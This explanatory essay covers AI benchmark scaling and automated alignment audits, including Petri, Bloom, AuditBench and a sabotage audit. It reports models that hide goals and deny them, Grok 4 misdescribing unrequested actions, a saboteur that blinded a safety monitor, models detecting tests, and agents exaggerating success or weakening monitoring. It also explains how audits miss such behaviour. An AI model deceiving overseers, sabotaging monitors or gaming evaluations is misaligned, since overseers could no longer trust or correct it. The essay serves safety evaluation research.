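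This takes a fair number of anchors. With 20, the difference between 73% and 88% has a standard error of about 12 points, so the 15-point gain could easily be due to chance. With 200, the standard error is about 4 points. Anchors also have to stay in use for a long time, which makes them more likely to leak into training data. If a leak raised the new model's anchor score from 88% to 95%, its estimated ability would rise from 2 to 2.9. The gain over the old model would look almost twice as large as it was, and the new questions would look harder than they were.

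ArenaBencher replaces every question in a benchmark, so the two versions share no anchor questions. But Liu and colleagues ran the same six models on both versions, and shared models can link two tests just as shared questions can.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It can compare two models that have never taken the same test if other models and tests link them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind, Wang's employer at the time. Their data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

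The index treats each benchmark as one large question and adds a slope to the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (ability − difficulty))

The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 13 more points of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

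A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them.

A developer could add each version of a self-evolving test to such an index as a separate benchmark, as long as some models had taken more than one version. The estimated difficulty of the latest version would be the least certain. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them, and a test that makes itself harder in every round would have this problem with each new version.

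The more serious limitation is that the index estimates only one overall ability for each model. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* presents a version with four abilities per model. That should describe specialised models better, but estimating all four requires enough overlapping benchmark scores.

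In Chen and colleagues' programming tests, Kimi-K2.5 without extended reasoning scored 69.4% on the original problems and 73.9% on the final ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning fell from 79.9% to 58.5%. Greater difficulty alone can't explain why one model's score rose while the other's fell sharply. Chance is also unlikely to explain a reversal this large, given 165 old problems and 100 new ones. The new test probably measured a somewhat different mix of skills.

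### Harder tasks or new kinds of task?

One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows how the mixture can change. The original problem gave a list of numbers and asked for a second list that satisfied an equation. By the fifth round, it had become a code-auditing task in which the model had to find a wrong answer that a faulty checking program would accept. By the ninth round, the fault appeared only when the list had more than 1,000 numbers, an odd length and a repeated value.

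This change comes closest to what Wang wants of any these systems made, because the new task requires a skill that the original did not. But programmers were already auditing code, and other changes were smaller. One AIME problem was to count the ways to place chips on a 5-by-5 grid so that no more will fit. After five rounds, it had become a similar counting problem on a 3-by-5 grid with an extra condition.

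ArenaBencher's judge discards any question that tests a different skill from the original, because Liu and colleagues want the revised benchmark to measure the same thing as before. Chen and colleagues are less strict, but their quality check still requires each new task to be recognisably connected to its source.

Huang, Liu and colleagues' system invents new dimensions but keeps one only if it improves a measure that includes how well the test separates existing models. A test for a behaviour that no present model shows would give every model the same score. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' test of strategic withholding, for example, models mostly did not withhold information by default. A system that selects for separation would probably discard such a test, even though the test might be the first to reveal the behaviour in a later model. A developer could avoid this by keeping such tests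 separately and rerunning them on every new model.

Finding new kinds of task conflicts with keeping scores comparable. Anchor items work only if the old and new questions measure the same ability. If a new version tests a different ability, a score on the old scale can mislead even when every answer is correct. The developer would do better to start a separate scale and report both scores.

For these reasons, the existing systems mostly make known kinds of tasks harder. This can delay saturation and replace leaked questions, which is useful, but Wang calls a different problem unsolved. A search that starts from mathematics problems and keeps the ones models fail is unlikely to produce a test of whether an assistant leaves out bad news.

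## Can models find failures that test designers did not foresee?

The systems that rewrite benchmarks start with existing test tasks. Other systems give a model more freedom to talk to a second model, put it in invented situations and look for anything wrong. This is the most ambitious form of Wang's proposal, and Anthropic was already checking new models this way a year before his essay.

In an earlier paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write more than 150 evaluations, which took far less human work than writing them by hand. The evaluations revealed behaviours that were new to researchers. For example, larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, a form of sycophancy. But people still had to choose the subjects, such as politics or the wish to avoid being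 shut down, before a model could write the questions.

### How Petri audits a model

Petri is a free auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported in May that a nonprofit had taken over its development when version 3.0 came out. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic also used auditing agents to study behaviours such as whistleblowing and self-preservation for the Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 system cards (the public reports that accompany new models).

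Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes an audit procedure that involves three models: an auditor, a judge and a target, which is the model under test.

1. A person writes a seed, a short paragraph about a situation to explore. One of the built-in seeds tests for sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode.
2. The auditor invents the details, including the user and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the target receives before the conversation starts.
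3. The auditor plays the user for up to 30 turns and makes up the results when the target uses a tool. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, citing the messages that support each score.

Anthropic's *Petri* reports that the first version ran 111 seeds on 14 models and drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and ran all 181 with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which gave 362 conversations for each target. Three judges from different companies scored every conversation.

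One result went slightly beyond what the designers had specified. xAI's Grok 4 had a high score for deceiving users, so Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts. They found that the model would take actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribe them when questioned. Petri already had separate dimensions for unrequested actions and for deception, but the researchers themselves found the link between the two.

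### How often auditors find a planted problem

Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so it is hard to say how many an audit missed. Researchers therefore plant a problem in a model and give the model to an auditor that doesn't know what the problem is.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, tested three agents this way. One agent investigated a model that had learned to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Single runs found the goal 13% of the time, and often failed because the agent stuck to an early theory. When another agent pooled the findings of many runs, the rate rose to 42%. If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but whoever read the ten reports would still have to recognise the right one.

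A second agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything concerning, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. The same agent found what the Claude 4 system card calls a "spiritual bliss" state, in which the model's conversations drift towards gratitude and spiritual joy. I doubt any benchmark author would have written a test for that, so it is probably the best example of an unforeseen finding, although it is more odd than dangerous.

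*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger set of planted problems. It contains 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each retrained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked, with four training recipes per behaviour. An agent investigated every version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could name up to ten suspicions each time, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than half the time with the best tools, in which another model generated many varied prompts. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real auditor would also have to follow up all the wrong ones.

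The average combines very different results for different behaviours. The agent easily found flattery, which appeared in nearly every reply, but it often failed to find behaviours that depended on the situation, because it never saw them happen. One model gave glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent discovered this by having the model write messages that a user might send. Some began with the user claiming to work at Anthropic, and the model gave the glowing feedback when the agent sent them back.

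Models that had learned a behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than models that had learned it from documents describing it. Nobody knows which kind of model is more like one that picks up a behaviour by accident, so it would be unwise to read 37% or 50% as the chance of catching a real problem.

### An audit with saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the procedure Anthropic uses before a release. They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, changed the monitor's detection rules so that it would find nothing. The team ran Petri with about 700 seeds, which gave about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to identify the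 saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had nearly always marked the incriminating transcripts correctly, but that evidence was lost when the system combined thousands of transcripts. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.04. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

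He found a dimension called "unprompted bizarre behavior" especially useful. It doesn't describe any particular fault, so a judge can use it to flag behavior that nobody has named. Broad categories like this are a simple way to widen a search, provided somebody reads the flagged results.

This was easier than it might have been because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit. But the two innocent models also behaved erratically, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. The automatic scores would have been enough to distinguish the saboteurs from the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less.

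### Measuring a behaviour once somebody has named it

Petri explores many behaviours, while its companion tool, Bloom, measures how often a single behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages. A model reads a researcher's description of the behaviour and works out what to look for. It then invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. An agent plays out these scenarios with the target model, and a judge scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

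Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage under instruction and a bias towards the model's own interests when it chooses between options. Each comparison used three sets of 100 conversations, and the work took only a few days. The current version runs through Petri, and researchers can start from one of 20 ready-made descriptions or write a new one, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*.

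To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give models ten unusual habits. Bloom distinguished nine of the altered models from the originals. The exception was self-promotion. The transcripts showed that the original model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so the apparent failure had revealed a real habit in an ordinary model.

They also compared the judges' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation of the 11 judges, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. That is good agreement, though with 40 transcripts the true figure for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. The researchers had improved the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes, which probably helped the models. GPT-5 was less consistent and often gave the same transcript different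 scores.

### A search without a list of suspects

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) came closest to a search in which nobody says what to look for. One model, the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject. The scientist starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, it is shown a random selection from the archive and writes a program for a new type of task, including instructions and a way to score the answers. It tries the task on the subject and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The archive records a surviving task as an ability if the subject consistently passes it, or as a weakness if the subject consistently fails.

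With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter, at about 10 cents each. They ranged from logic puzzles to legal interpretation. Even at the end, about a fifth of new proposals were different enough to keep.

Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scoring agreed fairly well with the reviewers' own, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect judge would score 1. The automatic scoring was slightly too lenient, and it agreed less with the reviewers on tasks they found very difficult.

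Two of the examples that Lu and colleagues highlight are less clear than they look, so discoveries made this way need checking before anyone relies on them. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, and the system recorded a failure. But the second step had already turned "dog" into "Dog", so a case-sensitive program would also have left it unchanged. In the other, GPT-4o described a solid from three views and was credited with surprisingly good spatial reasoning. Read literally, the front view is 7 units high (a 4-unit square under a 3-unit triangle) and the side view is 5 units high, so no object fits both.

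The choice of scientist changed what the search found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working on the same subject, produced 2,873 new tasks, including one to design a language for an underwater species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. They also advise developers to use the method alongside their existing safety tests.

This is open-ended in a way that Petri is not, because no person supplies the subjects. But a task counts as "new" if it differs from the rest of the archive, so it can still test something familiar. The experiments also used single questions, with each answer marked pass or fail. An assistant that leaves out bad news may pass every such task, because it still gives the advice the user requested.

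### Would an audit have found the fund adviser?

People write most of Petri's seeds, and the failures it can find depend on them. Anthropic's researchers get ideas from real incidents, safety research and conversations with colleagues, and they include behaviours that might matter only in more capable models. They then try drafts on a few models and drop those that seem unlikely to be informative. Older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are useful for this because they misbehave more readily. This saves effort, but a seed for a behaviour that no model yet shows could easily fail the trial.

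Models can do some of this work. *AlphaPetri* reports a small pilot in which machine-written seeds did as well as human-written ones, and its developers want a larger trial. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes a method that searches for categories of user questions that reliably make a model act out of character, though someone still has to define what counts as out of character.

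If Petri had received a seed about an assistant that recommends an investment fund, the auditor would have invented the fund, so the judge could have been given a complete list of its good and bad points. That would remove the main obstacle to measuring omissions. The judge might still miss many of them, but comparing totals across conversations could reveal a consistent habit. At the rates that Fox and colleagues' best method achieved on medical notes, the judge would flag about 18 of 50 conversations with an adviser that always left out the bad news, compared with three of 50 with an honest one.

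An occasional habit would be much harder to find. If the assistant left out bad news only for certain customers or products, the auditor would have to try the right ones, and the agents in AuditBench did badly at this. So an audit could probably have found Wang's example if the habit was common and a seed led the auditor to ask for advice. Without such a seed, finding it would have depended on luck.

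### Can a model audit something like itself?

An auditor may share its target's blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data. It helps to use models from several companies, as Petri 2.0 did. But those models were also trained on much of the same text, and Fox and colleagues' results suggest that many judges may be bad at noticing omissions.

A separate worry is that, before a release, the new model may be stronger than any model available to audit it. An auditor does have some advantages, because it controls the whole situation, can repeat it many times, and can return to an earlier point after a failed attempt. Skill at other work also doesn't guarantee skill at auditing. One of the planted habits in Bloom was to become more and more peppy during a conversation. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the altered and original models differed by only about one point on this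 habit, compared with about six for other auditors.

None of the planted-problem tests used a target clearly stronger than its auditor, so they don't show whether auditing would work on such a target. Lu and colleagues found lower agreement with people on very difficult tasks, which is a reason to expect difficulty. One possible solution is to have the target describe itself. *Introspection Adapters*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, presents a method for training a model to report behaviours it picked up in later training. The method also worked on models trained in very different ways.

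Target models can also recognise an audit. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds to make them more believable and added a classifier that sends the auditor's implausible messages back for rewriting. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. It fell by 21.7% with the new seeds alone and by 37.2% with the classifier alone. Nobody could measure how often a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

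In more realistic tests, several targets took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because the opportunity to misbehave now came later in the conversation, among routine details, and they missed it. A lower score could therefore mean that a model had overlooked the opportunity.

Meridian Labs' *Dish* describes an add-on, released with version 3.0, that runs the target inside real programming software, such as Claude Code, with the actual system prompt and tools. The auditor then has less to invent, though it still plays the user.

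The most direct way to avoid staged scenes is to examine real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used judge models to search 8,600 real transcripts of programming agents for cases where an agent exaggerated its success or weakened monitoring without permission. In one public collection of 4,990 transcripts, about 95 (1.9%) contained a severe case of the second behaviour. But real logs contain only situations that have already come up, and in this study people had again chosen the two behaviours in advance.

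Anthropic itself calls evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment". That seems right, and it applies with most force to a clean result.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are so rare that an audit of ordinary size would miss them even with a perfect auditor and judge. If 2,100 conversations contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700, the upper 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar conversations a day would have more than 1,400 failures daily.

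*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a failure, rather than counting failures. Anthropic describes the method as a way to forecast risks after release from very limited test data. For a specific harmful reply, a tester can multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the reply's successive tokens. This gives the probability of the reply even when it is one in a million and the reply never appears in testing.

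They then look at the riskiest prompt in the sample. A larger sample will usually contain a riskier one, and the increase follows a regular pattern that a tester can extend. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, the pattern is roughly

−ln p = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that the tester fits to the data. The figures below are invented, with −ln p starting at 14 and shrinking by 30% for each tenfold increase in prompts.

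| Number of prompts | −ln p | Chance of failure on the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 950 |
| 100,000 | 4.8 | 1 in 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 29 |

A developer who ran each of 1,000 prompts once would very probably see no failure. But by fitting the first two rows, the developer could forecast that a million prompts would include one that fails about 3% of the time. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts held for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemicals.

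The forecast assumes that later users will send the same sort of prompts as the testers did, so the pattern may not hold if they start using the model for something new. It also covers only the model under test, and only failures that somebody has described well enough to calculate their probability. A developer can use it to predict whether a known problem will appear at scale, and it would be sensible to try it on an odd reply that turns up once in an audit.
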